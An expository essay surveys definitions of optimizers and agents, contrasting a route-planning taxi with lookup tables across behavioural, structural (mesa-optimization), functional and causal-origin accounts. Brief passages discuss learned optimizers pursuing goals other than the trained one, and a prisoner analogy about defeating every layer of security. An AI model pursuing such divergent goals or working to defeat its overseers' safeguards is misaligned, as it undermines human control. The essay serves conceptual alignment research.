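They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each simple device was in effect a lookup table with 24 rows, one for each combination of the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was strongly favoured. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was favoured by about 900 to 1. The agent description was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple rule. A triangle that followed the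 walls was classified as a device, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them.

The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon would count as an agent even if it had been following a table of a planner's moves. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result. They give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

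The general version of their method favours short descriptions by giving a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. In the taxi example, if both descriptions can use the map and each junction has four possible turns, listing the turns for twenty junctions takes 40 bits, while naming one of twenty destinations takes about 4.3 bits. If both descriptions predict every turn correctly, the agent description outweighs the list of turns by a factor of 2⁴⁰/20, or about 55 billion, whether the taxi contains a planner or a table.

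However, a device description could also be a route-finding program. Suppose that such a program takes 1,000 bits, and that the town has 10,000 junctions. Listing the turns takes 20,000 bits, but the program and its destination take only about 1,013. The agent description is then at most about 1,000 bits shorter than the device description, no matter how many junctions the town has. Orseau and colleagues show more generally that if the prior ignores computing time, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter, a program that works out what the agent would do.

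One way to restore the difference is to penalize slow programs as well as long ones. But this penalty doesn't count the planning time in the agent description, so nearly everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal twice.

A preference for short or fast descriptions therefore takes into account which mechanisms could produce the behaviour and be described briefly or run quickly, but not which mechanism does produce it. In the larger town, the shortest device description is a planner even if the taxi contains a table with 10,000 rows. Yudkowsky's test for when to treat something as an optimizer has the same feature. He recommends doing so if stating its goal and its power shortens our description of what it does and no other description does better. A coin that always lands heads fails this test because "it wants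 to land heads" adds nothing to "it lands heads".

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but its measure uses no prior over descriptions. A policy scores highly for a goal if we can predict its decisions much better than chance by assuming that it pursues that goal.

To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider every level of success that a policy could achieve. At each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still being that successful. These are the model policies. For a single decision d in situation s, with n options, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

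MEG(π) = max E[log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where π′ ranges over the model policies and E is the average over the situations that arise and the decisions that π makes. The second term is what blind guessing would achieve. For a series of decisions, the differences are added together before taking the average.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model policy does the same. That policy's average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for two options and equals 1 bit.

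A policy gets the maximum MEG score if it is the only optimal policy, so a table of uniquely best moves scores as high as a planner. With 1,024 options and a single best one, both score 10 bits, as they do on Yudkowsky's measure. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 on MEG, the same as one that always runs towards it, because MEG reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. Yudkowsky's measure instead gives the worst possible outcome a score of 0.

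MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind blowing towards the cliff. The score fell as they made a good policy act at random more often. It also fell, even for optimal policies, when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

The MEG score depends heavily on which variables we choose. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if we measure its goal-directedness towards its own actions and allow every possible goal, because one of those goals will be to act exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. The same applies to Block's conversational table. To learn anything from MEG, we would have to choose some effect of the conversation,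 such as whether the judge buys a car, and see how well goals concerning that effect predict the replies. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative, but this still wouldn't show whether the replies came from a table.

### How far behaviour takes us

A behavioural account is useful because we often want to know what a system will do to the world, and we can often predict this without examining its internals. Dennett imagines a woman who answers the phone and tells her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with the boss. A human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle, while a Martian physicist would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way. Similarly, if we know that a taxi always heads for the station, we can predict that it will end up there even after being towed elsewhere, and learning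 that it runs on a lookup table wouldn't improve the prediction. The same is true of a chess opponent that always wins, or of a machine that pursues something harmful.

But these predictions are reliable only for the kinds of input on which we know the policy. Suppose the town builds a twenty-first junction and adds it to the planner's map. The planner can find a route from there, but the table has no row for it. A behaviourist can fairly reply that the two systems never had the same policy, because their behaviour includes what they would do at the new junction, though this doesn't help anyone who has watched the taxis at only twenty junctions. As *grokking the intentional stance* explains, a model that predicts a system well in unfamiliar situations needs further assumptions about how the system works or learns.

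MEG has the same limitation, because it depends on the situations that a policy actually encounters. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the world. They think looking inside a system might solve this, though in 2024 they still found behavioural methods more practical for neural networks.

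They also suggest looking at how behaviour changes under interventions, an idea they take from Zachary Kenton and colleagues. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's informal test for an agent, which is whether the system would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires the taxi so that "left" makes it turn right, and updates the planner's model to match, the planner will reverse its instructions. The twenty-row table can't respond to this change, but a larger table with rows for it would pass the test as well as the planner does, so the test only detects tables that lack those rows.

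A table's score on a behavioural measure also includes work that somebody else did. Yudkowsky remarks that Deep Blue's programmers only had to build the chess computer once, although the program itself had to optimize each game individually. A finished table does no such optimization. If it returns the best schedule for each of twenty days, with 1,024 possibilities every day, it scores 200 bits in total without comparing any schedules.

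## Definitions that look at internal structure

We have to look at how a system works to credit it only with the optimizing it does itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed a definition based on internal structure in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and much later discussion starts from it.

### Internal search

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition was meant mainly for neural networks. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well. The trained network may or may not search as well. The paper uses the term "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below", for a network that does.

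The taxi's planner passes this test, since it lists routes, scores each by its length and keeps the shortest. The twenty-row table fails every part of it. At junction 7, the table produces "turn left" with no alternatives, and it has no measure of length to score that turn by. Hubinger and colleagues say that a "tabular model", which learns the right output for every input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer.

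An objective matters here only if the program uses it to choose outputs. The builder could add a memory cell to the table containing the words "take the shortest route", but this wouldn't help, because the program would never use it. Daniel Filan raised a related puzzle when he interviewed Hubinger on the podcast AXRP. A bad programmer writes a maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" favours long paths, and another called "my_maximizer" contains a routine that finds the minimum. The program therefore finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger answered that its real objective is the opposite of the labelled one.

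A program that uses a lookup table may search for the right row by comparing the present input with one stored input after another, but it is looking for a matching input, not a good output. If somebody replaced every response in a table of excellent chess moves with a blunder, the program would go through the same rows in the same order and stop in the same place. We could describe it as maximizing a score that is 1 for a row whose input matches and 0 for any other row, but that score doesn't depend on the quality of the response, so maximizing it can't explain why the moves are good. With some tables, such as Yudkowsky's grid of products, the program can go straight to the right entry without comparing anything.

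### Why look inside?

One reason for a structural test is that an objective is too easy to find in a system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for whatever a system appears to be optimizing, and say that arguably everything has one, if only the trivial goal of acting exactly as it does. They attribute a bottle cap's ability to keep water in the bottle to its designer, who searched for something that would do so.

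Hubinger also said in the interview that he wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training favours some internal arrangements over others, such as simple ones, so he needed a definition based on internal structure. Filan objected that training selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed, but replied that systems can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. For example, a network might learn to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. In larger mazes with the arrow in the middle, it may head for the exit or for the arrow, and its behaviour in the small mazes couldn't have told us which. Similarly, a network that searches and one that relies on rules of thumb might be indistinguishable until they meet something new.

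These are good reasons to look inside a system if we have seen only some of its behaviour. They don't apply to a complete giant table, because it matches the planner on every input. Anyone who denies that the table is an optimizer needs another reason, such as wanting to know where and when the optimizing happens.

Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of this, which measures optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky does. Training supplies P bits in total. There are N situations, each requiring a completely different policy, and it takes f(x) bits of training to produce a system that can supply x bits of its own at runtime. Each situation then receives

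(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000,000, and training a system to do 10 bits of search uses up 100,000. With 1,000 situations, a system that doesn't search gets 1,000 bits for each, and the system that searches gets 900 + 10 = 910. With a million situations, the figures are 1 and 0.9 + 10 = 10.9. Search therefore becomes more attractive as situations become more varied. They call this a toy model and admit that many of its assumptions are questionable, but it describes the table's position well. The builder of a giant table keeps x at zero however large N becomes, so P has to grow in proportion to N.

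### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 definition, Abram Demski divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try any of its options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. Training a neural network is usually like this, because it doesn't matter how bad the early versions were. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can't fly several paths and keep the best, so every adjustment to its course matters, and the alternatives are only paths it might have taken.

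Demski complains that the 2019 definition covers selection and rules out control. The post lists examples that seem increasingly like agents. Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or moving parts. Thermostats measure the temperature and correct it. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, apparently without an explicit internal target. Guided missiles can use a simple model of the world, though they probably calculate their course from formulas without searching. Chess programs do search, and they combine selection and control because they control one real game by selecting among imaginary continuations of it.

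The table is not a selection process, because it never tries out more than one option. It doesn't generally work like a thermostat either. A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the room's temperature with 20 and turns on the heating if the room is colder. A table that did the same job would have a row for every temperature, with "on" next to 17 and "off" next to 21. Whoever filled in the rows would have made the comparisons, and the table would only contain the results.

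However, Demski says that control is "more externally defined", so it depends on how effective a controller is, whatever goes on inside it. The taxi's table is a controller by that standard because it still gets the taxi to the station after a tow. Like a plant, it can be a controller without having an explicit target. A fixed list of turns fails after a tow, so it is more like the bottle cap.

The table is therefore a case of control without selection, and the reverse is also possible. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that a system searches within its model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the search may not optimize anything outside it. For example, a planner with a map of the wrong town would still compare routes but might never reach the station. The 2019 test would count this planner as an optimizer but exclude a table that reaches the station every time.

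### Is the definition too narrow?

The 2019 definition excludes thermostats because a thermostat considers no alternatives, even though it may contain an explicit target. Few people would object to that. Excluding humans would be a bigger problem, because Hubinger and colleagues use them to illustrate mesa-optimization. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it produced people who pursue other aims, sometimes by deciding not to have children.

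In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argues that humans don't fit the definition. In the comments, he says that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, so the decision depends mostly on the rules of thumb that produce those alternatives. He also doubts that the brain compares them using an explicit objective, by which he means one that somebody could easily extract.

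His other example is a small neural network that learns to play a game in which heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn rewards. The network moves along the wall if there are no keys on the board, and otherwise moves towards the key in sight. Its only selection happens at the end, when it picks the action with the highest output, although an observer might think it was searching for the best way to collect keys. Barnett worries that such a network could still go badly wrong in a new setting by competently pursuing keys when it should do something else.

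One commenter replied with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol would walk through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour on his escape. Psychologically, Bob resembles Carol, but someone designing a prison should group him with Alice, because both of them will look for a way to defeat every layer of security at once. The commenter concluded that we should ask whether explicit optimization accounts for an appreciable part of a system's behaviour, not whether it accounts for all of it.

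On this more generous reading, people count as optimizers. Hubinger says similarly in the interview that humans clearly search and plan at least some of the time, though he calls them "relatively non-central" examples. The table still doesn't count, because none of its behaviour comes from search at runtime. But Barnett's worry still applies. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. The planner's giant table is an extreme example of how search might not be necessary.

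### Two ideas of search

People who agree that optimizers search may still disagree about what search is. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov defines search as evaluating multiple candidates before returning the best, and considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By this measure, he says, human problem-solving isn't very search-like, since people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities.

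In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that this picture leaves out most of what makes good searches efficient. Someone planning a trip to the grocery shop looks for a gap in her calendar, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever she will be. If she is buying frozen food, she chooses a time when she will be going home afterwards. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans, so she doesn't have to imagine hundreds of complete trips and compare them.

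Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. The search takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. We evaluate the plan's consequences to see whether the search succeeded, but the search doesn't have to work by evaluating consequences.

Wentworth points out that such a process is retargetable, which is also useful within the search itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento by calling the same procedure with a nearer destination. Many of its shortcuts also carry over to new goals. For example, preferring roads that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination works tolerably well for most pairs of cities. Wentworth explains that shortcuts tend to depend on the surroundings, which stay the same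 when the goal changes.

Wentworth gave much the same definition in the discussion of Vendrov's post, and a commenter objected that it was far too broad and seemed to include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. That rules out the taxi's twenty-row table, which can only get the taxi to the station, but it doesn't rule out every table, because a builder can add as many problems as she likes.

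Oliver Sourbut made a related objection in a comment on Wentworth's post. He would reserve "search" for processes that evaluate proposals, even if they consider only one and accept it. His example of a process that doesn't do this is the standard formula for fitting a line to data. For a simpler example, suppose we want the number with the smallest total squared distance from 2, 4 and 9. A search program could try many numbers and keep the best. Another program could add the three numbers and divide by three, which gives 5. The average is the right answer for any three numbers, and the program calculates it after receiving them, without proposing or scoring anything. Vendrov makes the same point with a method for solving equations, which he is willing to call optimization but not search.

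The averaging program fails the 2019 test, but it isn't a table either. So if we look inside an unfamiliar system and don't find a search, we can't conclude that the system has stored its answers.

### A table indexed by its goal

The taxi's 400-row table is a harder case for Wentworth's definition. Given a destination, the table supplies a turn at every junction, and these turns together make up a plan. But the program doesn't compute any plan, since the rows for the hospital were already in the table and choosing the hospital as the destination only changes which rows the program reads.

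We might also require, for example, success with goals that the builder didn't foresee. A passenger may want to stop at the bakery, the bank and the school in the quickest order. A planner that accepts any scoring rule can find that route, but the 400-row table can't. However, the builder could have run the planner in advance for every possible set of stops. With twenty junctions there are 2²⁰ sets, so a table with a row for each combination of current junction and remaining stops has 20 × 2²⁰ rows, or about 21 million, which would fit on a phone. She wouldn't need to foresee this passenger's errands in any ordinary sense, just as Block's programmers don't need to guess what a judge will want to talk about.

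Perhaps we should require a retargetable system to succeed with goals outside the range that its builder covered. Every particular table fails this requirement, because we can always choose a goal that it doesn't list. But for any finite set of goals, some table covers them all, so no finite test of this kind rules out tables in general. In practice, if passengers can state their goals in ordinary sentences, the table would be too large to build, as Block's conversational table would be. In another comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis observed that agents in the real world often face problems for which they couldn't have memorized even a nearly correct response. Regular success with such problems is therefore evidence against a table, as a long conversation is.

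A different requirement is that the system use the same parts for different goals. The planner has one map and one procedure for comparing routes, which it uses for every destination. If a road turns out to be a kilometre longer than the map shows, correcting one number improves the planner's routes to every destination that the error affected. In the 400-row table, someone has to find and rewrite each affected row. This requirement excludes the table however many goals it covers. It also fits Wentworth's observation that shortcuts carry over from one goal to another. But it concerns the system's internal structure, so his definition can't rely only on inputs and outputs. A system can also meet the requirement without search, since the averaging program uses the same steps for any set of readings.

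### Five programs with one policy

Suppose five taxis drive to the station by the shortest route from anywhere in town, so they share one policy for that destination. The first uses a full planner, which compares whole routes at every junction. The second uses a caching planner, which does the same but stores each answer and reuses it when the same junction and destination come up again. The third uses a distance program, which stores the shortest distance to the station from each junction. If one road is 2 kilometres long and leads to a junction 6 kilometres from the station, and another is 3 kilometres long and leads to a junction 4 kilometres from the station, the program compares 8 with 7 and the taxi takes the second road. The other two use the 400-row table and the twenty-row table.

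| Program | What it scores at a junction | Optimizer on the 2019 definition? | Follows a new destination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | Whole routes | Yes | Yes |
| Caching planner | Whole routes the first time, then nothing | Yes at first, then unclear | Yes |
| Distance program | Up to four roads | Apparently | Only with new distances |
| 400-row table | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Twenty-row table | Nothing | No | No |

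All five pass a purely behavioural test such as Flint's and meet Demski's external notion of control. The last two columns differ. The 2019 definition separates the distance program from the 400-row table. Under retargetability, the 400-row table belongs with the planners and the distance program with the twenty-row table, because distances to the station don't help in finding the hospital. Similarly, in chess, stored values that show how close a position is to a win are little use to a program that must keep as many pawns as possible. So these definitions are not just different cutoffs on one scale from planner to table.

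Once the caching planner has driven to the station from every junction, its store contains everything in the twenty-row table, and it only looks up its turns on later trips there. Deleting its search code would not change any of those trips. Hubinger and colleagues describe an optimizer as something that "is internally searching", which suggests that the planner has stopped being one. But they also say that what matters is which algorithm a system implements, and this algorithm still includes a search that will run when a passenger asks for the hospital. Filan noticed the same ambiguity in people. He took Hubinger's account to imply that someone who makes a plan at the start of the year is still an optimizer while carrying it out. It seems reasonable to judge the planner by its whole algorithm when predicting what the taxi might do next, and by the part that is running when explaining where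 today's turns come from.

The distance program technically passes the 2019 test, because it scores several roads by the length of the journey and picks the best. But most of the work went into computing the twenty distances. Vendrov says he wouldn't call an algorithm very search-like if it took just five small steps towards a better answer, because most of the optimization would come from whatever set up its starting point. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares present neural networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. She relies on judgements formed over years of working through positions slowly, so her move approximates the result of a search she isn't carrying out. The post concludes that mesa-optimization comes in degrees, with no sharp starting point.

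Counting the candidates a system considers lets us treat optimization as a matter of degree, but the count doesn't measure how well the system optimizes. As a program's stored judgements improve, it can consider fewer alternatives without choosing worse actions. Vendrov remarks that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action.

The line between the distance program and the tables is also less sharp than it looks. We could add up the distances beforehand and store a total for each road at each junction, so that the program only has to pick the lowest of up to four numbers. We could then replace the lowest total at each junction with 1 and the others with 0, and have the program pick the highest. It would still be choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates, as Barnett's network does at its last step, but its stored numbers would contain the same information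 as the twenty-row table. This example supports NicholasKees and janus, who say that trying to describe the general class of computation the 2019 definition is meant to capture makes it clear that we don't know what "search" is.

A defender of the definition could insist that a score measure something about the outcome, as a distance does, rather than just record which option won an earlier comparison. That would exclude the ones and zeros. The distance program would still be a mixed case, since it measures the next stretch of road but looks up the remaining distance in a table.

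## Definitions that look to a table's origin

Two taxis can run on identical tables with different origins. A planner may have filled in one table by comparing routes in advance, while a computer fault may have written the same twenty turns into the other taxi's memory by chance. Because the taxis behave alike and run the same program, any behavioural or structural definition applies to both tables or to neither. Distinguishing them requires a definition based on origin.

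Two accounts look to a table's origin, and they are easy to confuse. The historical account is about what a thing is for, while the causal-origin account is about which process gets credit for its behavior. Suppose a taxi firm copies a planner's table into its new taxis because the taxis already using it have been reaching the station. On the historical account, this gives the copies a purpose. But the firm didn't compare any routes, so on the causal-origin account the planner still gets the credit.

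### What a thing is for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a short analysis of function, which *Functional explanation* sets out. The function of an item is F if

(a) the item is there because it does F, and
(b) F is a consequence of the item's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both happen because the heart is there, but only pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only pumping is the heart's function.

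Another philosopher, Robert Cummins, objected to explanations of this sort. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* reports his argument that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to why it is there, since it can't pump anything until it exists. The usual answer is that the explanation concerns earlier hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited the same kind of heart.

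Wright's conditions are also too weak. Suppose a pebble in a stream props up a boulder. The pebble stays there because it props up the boulder, since the current would otherwise carry it away. Nobody would say that the pebble is for propping up the boulder.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a more demanding definition. Roughly, a thing can have F as its "proper function" in two ways. First, it may be a copy of earlier things that did F, and exist because they did F. Hearts qualify in this way, but the pebble doesn't, because it isn't a copy of anything. Second, it may have F as a "derived proper function", which means that it was produced by a device that has F as a proper function and normally achieves F by making things like it.

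A table can have a purpose in two ways. If a planner's function is to get taxis to the station, and it normally does this by writing tables, each table has the derived function of getting a taxi to the station. If a taxi firm then copies a table because it worked, the copies have this function in the same way that hearts have theirs.

This explains how a table can contain a mistake. Suppose a copying error changes the row for junction 7 from "turn left" to "turn right". A description of what the table does would list the right turn along with all the others. On Millikan's definition, the table is still for getting the taxi to the station, so the row is defective. Her examples are a can opener that won't open cans and a diseased heart that can't pump. Cummins's definition of function doesn't allow for such defects, because it requires a thing to be able to perform its function. His definition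 also arguably gives clouds the function of making rain within the water cycle. Millikan agrees that clouds function as rain producers but denies that they have a purpose.

The standard counterexample to historical accounts is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson introduced in 1987 in a discussion of thought and meaning. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and starts writing philosophy. Swampman's heart seems to be for pumping blood, but it has no ancestors and did not arise by selection.

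Millikan considers a double of the same sort, formed when scattered molecules happen to come together. She accepts that its heart has no proper function, that its eyes aren't for finding its way about, and that its scratching of an itch has no purpose. She defends this by saying that she is giving a theoretical definition of "function", like the definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79, rather than describing how people use the word. Competent speakers have mistaken fool's gold for gold, and they could likewise be wrong about the double's heart. She adds that nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever existed without the right kind of history, so in our world the outward signs of purpose are perfectly reliable. But she says in a footnote that the definition would stand even if such a double really existed on some planet.

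This reply is reasonable if our talk of purposes refers to a single phenomenon, as our talk of gold refers to a single element. It also means that nobody can refute Millikan just by imagining an accidental table that seems to have a purpose. Whether any table, accidental or not, is an optimizer is a separate question.

### Bottle caps and livers

A thing can have a purpose without being an optimizer. The best-known example is the bottle cap, which Abram Demski suggested in conversation with Daniel Filan. Filan uses it in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* to argue against definitions that count a system as optimizing an objective if the objective's value is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so these definitions seem to imply that the cap is optimizing the amount of water in the bottle. Filan objects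 that the cap is just a rigid object, and that the optimizer was whoever designed it to keep the water in.

He admits that this example isn't decisive, because a definition could exclude anything that is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. So he adds the example of his liver, which is hard to describe simply. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would leave him richer. Even so, it seems wrong to say his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

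A commenter suggested that the definition was nearly right, but that things like caps and livers are "downstream from an optimizer". Filan replied that this would make the earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. The commenter answered that the optimizer must also be among the thing's causes, which rules out the earth's crust and brings the proposal closer to a historical account. Millikan's definition can also explain what is wrong with the claim about Filan's income. Livers exist because earlier livers kept animals alive, for instance by breaking down toxins, not because they raised anyone's income.

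Like the bottle cap, the taxi's table has a purpose, which is to get the taxi to the station. Replacing its rows with random turns would leave the taxi wandering about town. But neither fact shows that the table compares anything. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that would keep itself on the bottle whatever anyone did. The commenter thought the difference between this cap and an ordinary one was that it would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances. But a giant table could control the arms just as well, because it would have a row for every circumstance.

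Filan later noticed that the definition he had criticized also fails in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of story philosophers use to discuss moral responsibility. In the usual version, someone acts for her own reasons, while somebody else stands ready to make her do the same thing if she wavers. The equivalent for a taxi is a planner with a lookup table as a backup. If the planner disappeared, the table would take over and the taxi would still reach the station, so the planner makes no difference to the result, even though it works out every turn. This is a reason to assign credit according to what actually determined the turns, rather than what would have happened otherwise.

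### Tracing a table to its source

Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* centers on this question, although its subject is consciousness. He imagines replacing a human brain with a giant table that lists a response to every possible sequence of sensory inputs. The body still talks about its inner life and writes papers on consciousness. It seems to be a kind of philosophical zombie, something that acts conscious but isn't.

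Yudkowsky takes his method from a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, in which they traced a toy's motion back through its causes. The toy moves because the boy wound its spring, the boy could wind it because he had eaten, and the food grew because the sun was shining. Yudkowsky suggests tracing improbability in the same way. Hardly any of the possible tables would produce humanlike conversation, so if someone says that a skull contains one that does, we should ask what selected it.

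Somebody might have computed the table from a complete description of a brain. This would mean working out how that brain responds to every possible input, and Yudkowsky thinks doing so would create an enormous number of conscious people. Some would be in extreme pain, and most would have gone mad because their inputs made no sense. The table's papers about consciousness would come from these people. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which produces speech about consciousness because a conscious person is on the line.

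Block would not call his own machine a radio, because his programmers never hear the judge's questions. That difference matters less here, because one of the simulated people received the exact question that the judge later asks.

A philosopher might instead say that a random process generated the table. Yudkowsky replies that a random source is like a huge bin of every possible table, nearly all of them gibberish, and doesn't explain why anyone drew out one that talks like a person. If some procedure recognized the right table, that procedure was probably conscious, and the table still relays its output as a phone would, only less directly.

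Finally, the philosopher might insist that in his story, somebody draws the right table by pure luck. Yudkowsky says that by stipulating which table is drawn, the philosopher, a conscious person, has chosen it himself from all the tables he could have asked us to imagine. And when we wonder what the table would output if asked about its inner life, our own brains supply the answer.

The taxi's table covers twenty junctions with four possible turns at each, so there are 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ possible tables, or about 1.1 trillion. If every junction has one best turn, exactly one of these tables is right. A planner that fills in the rows supplies 2 bits for each, or 40 in total. If someone instead makes a bin of all the tables and picks out the right one by checking its routes, all 40 bits come from the picking and none from making the bin. Someone who draws blindly from the bin gets the right table about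 once in 1.1 trillion attempts, and even then nothing has supplied the bits.

Tracing a table to its origin also works well for optimization, which we can already measure in bits. It explains why a table's excellent answers are no evidence that the table computed them. But good answers don't have to come from a search. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The winning method is to leave a multiple of four. A program can fill in a table for this game by dividing each number of matches by four and storing the remainder, without comparing any moves. To find an optimizer in this table's history, we may have to go back to whoever discovered the rule.

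It is also unclear how far back to trace a table's origin. The planner filled in the table, a programmer wrote the planner, and evolution shaped the programmer's brain, so evolution might get the credit for all the optimization, just as every answer in Feynman's game eventually leads to the sun. But optimization differs from energy in that a process can supply more bits of it than went into making the process. Suppose, as before, that a route-finding program is 1,000 bits long and that the town has 10,000 junctions. The programmer had to single out one program among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of that length. Given a map, the program singles out one table among 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and it can do the same for other towns, including ones the programmer may never have heard of.

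A sensible rule is to trace an answer back only as far as the process that worked it out for the particular problem. At junction 7 that process is the planner, because the programmer never considered what to do there. The rule agrees with Block's view that Jones deserves the credit for the table's pun. Yudkowsky describes a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness, and traces its remarks to the people who wrote the originals. Under this rule, if the chatbot combined those writings to solve a new problem, it would get some of the credit for the solution.

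Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning against people who expect an arbitrarily designed AI to turn out moral. Most possible designs would not behave well, so anyone who predicts good behaviour has to explain how somebody will select a design that produces it.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

In 2019 the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant similarly conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. He tentatively defined an agent-like architecture as one that has a model of the world and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

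Garrabrant emphasized that these terms were still vague, and that much of the work would be finding definitions that make the conjecture true without making it trivial. For example, we could define agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce, but then the conjecture would be true by definition.

The part about causal history covers tables that a planner filled in, and the part about attention covers a program that prints every possible table. This program can be very short and contains nothing like an agent, yet its output includes a table that plays perfect chess. The output is useless until somebody finds that table, and finding it takes something like a planner.

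Taken literally, the clause about attention makes the conjecture impossible to refute by example. If a geologist discovered that a glacier had scratched the taxi's twenty turns into a rock, the rock would not refute the conjecture, because the geologist is an agent and she brought it to our attention. The same would be true of any other example that a person reported.

We can test the conjecture by asking how much of the selection came from the geologist's attention. If she examined a trillion rocks and reported the only one with a working table, her search accounts for nearly all of the 40 bits. If it was the first rock she ever examined, her attention accounts for none of them. Garrabrant thought the conjecture might have to be probabilistic, and a probabilistic version allows for one such rock if it is unlikely enough. But it would be strong evidence against the conjecture if people kept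 finding working tables on the first rocks they picked up.

Whoever invents a thought experiment can choose from everything imaginable. A philosopher who asks us to suppose that a random table is correct has selected all 40 bits. So even the testable version can't be refuted by imaginary cases, and it places no limits on what is logically possible. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, so it doesn't conflict with the conjecture.

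Animals are a harder case because they exist. The digger wasp *Sphex* is famous for responding to the same stimulus with the same routine, like a table with few rows. Natural selection shaped that routine by keeping the variants that reproduced, but it has no model of the world in the ordinary sense. The wasp may therefore be a counterexample to the conjecture, unless natural selection counts as an agent-like architecture. But if it does, perhaps any process that yields information about what leads to what also counts, and the conjecture claims little more than that reliable success requires information. Garrabrant wanted to include evolution, but suspected that evolution on its own couldn't produce behaviour much more agent-like than the wasp's. Whether some version of the conjecture is both true and interesting depends on exact definitions, which formal work on agent structure tries to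 provide.

### Agents that would have acted differently

Another way to take a table's origin into account is to ask whether its rows would have been different in a different world. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formally define an agent using Kenton's test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast agents with things that are only accidentally suited to some result, such as a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe but would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

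They illustrate the definition with a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side the rest of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

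0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so it should go right.

The causal graph for this world contains the chain

D → X → U.

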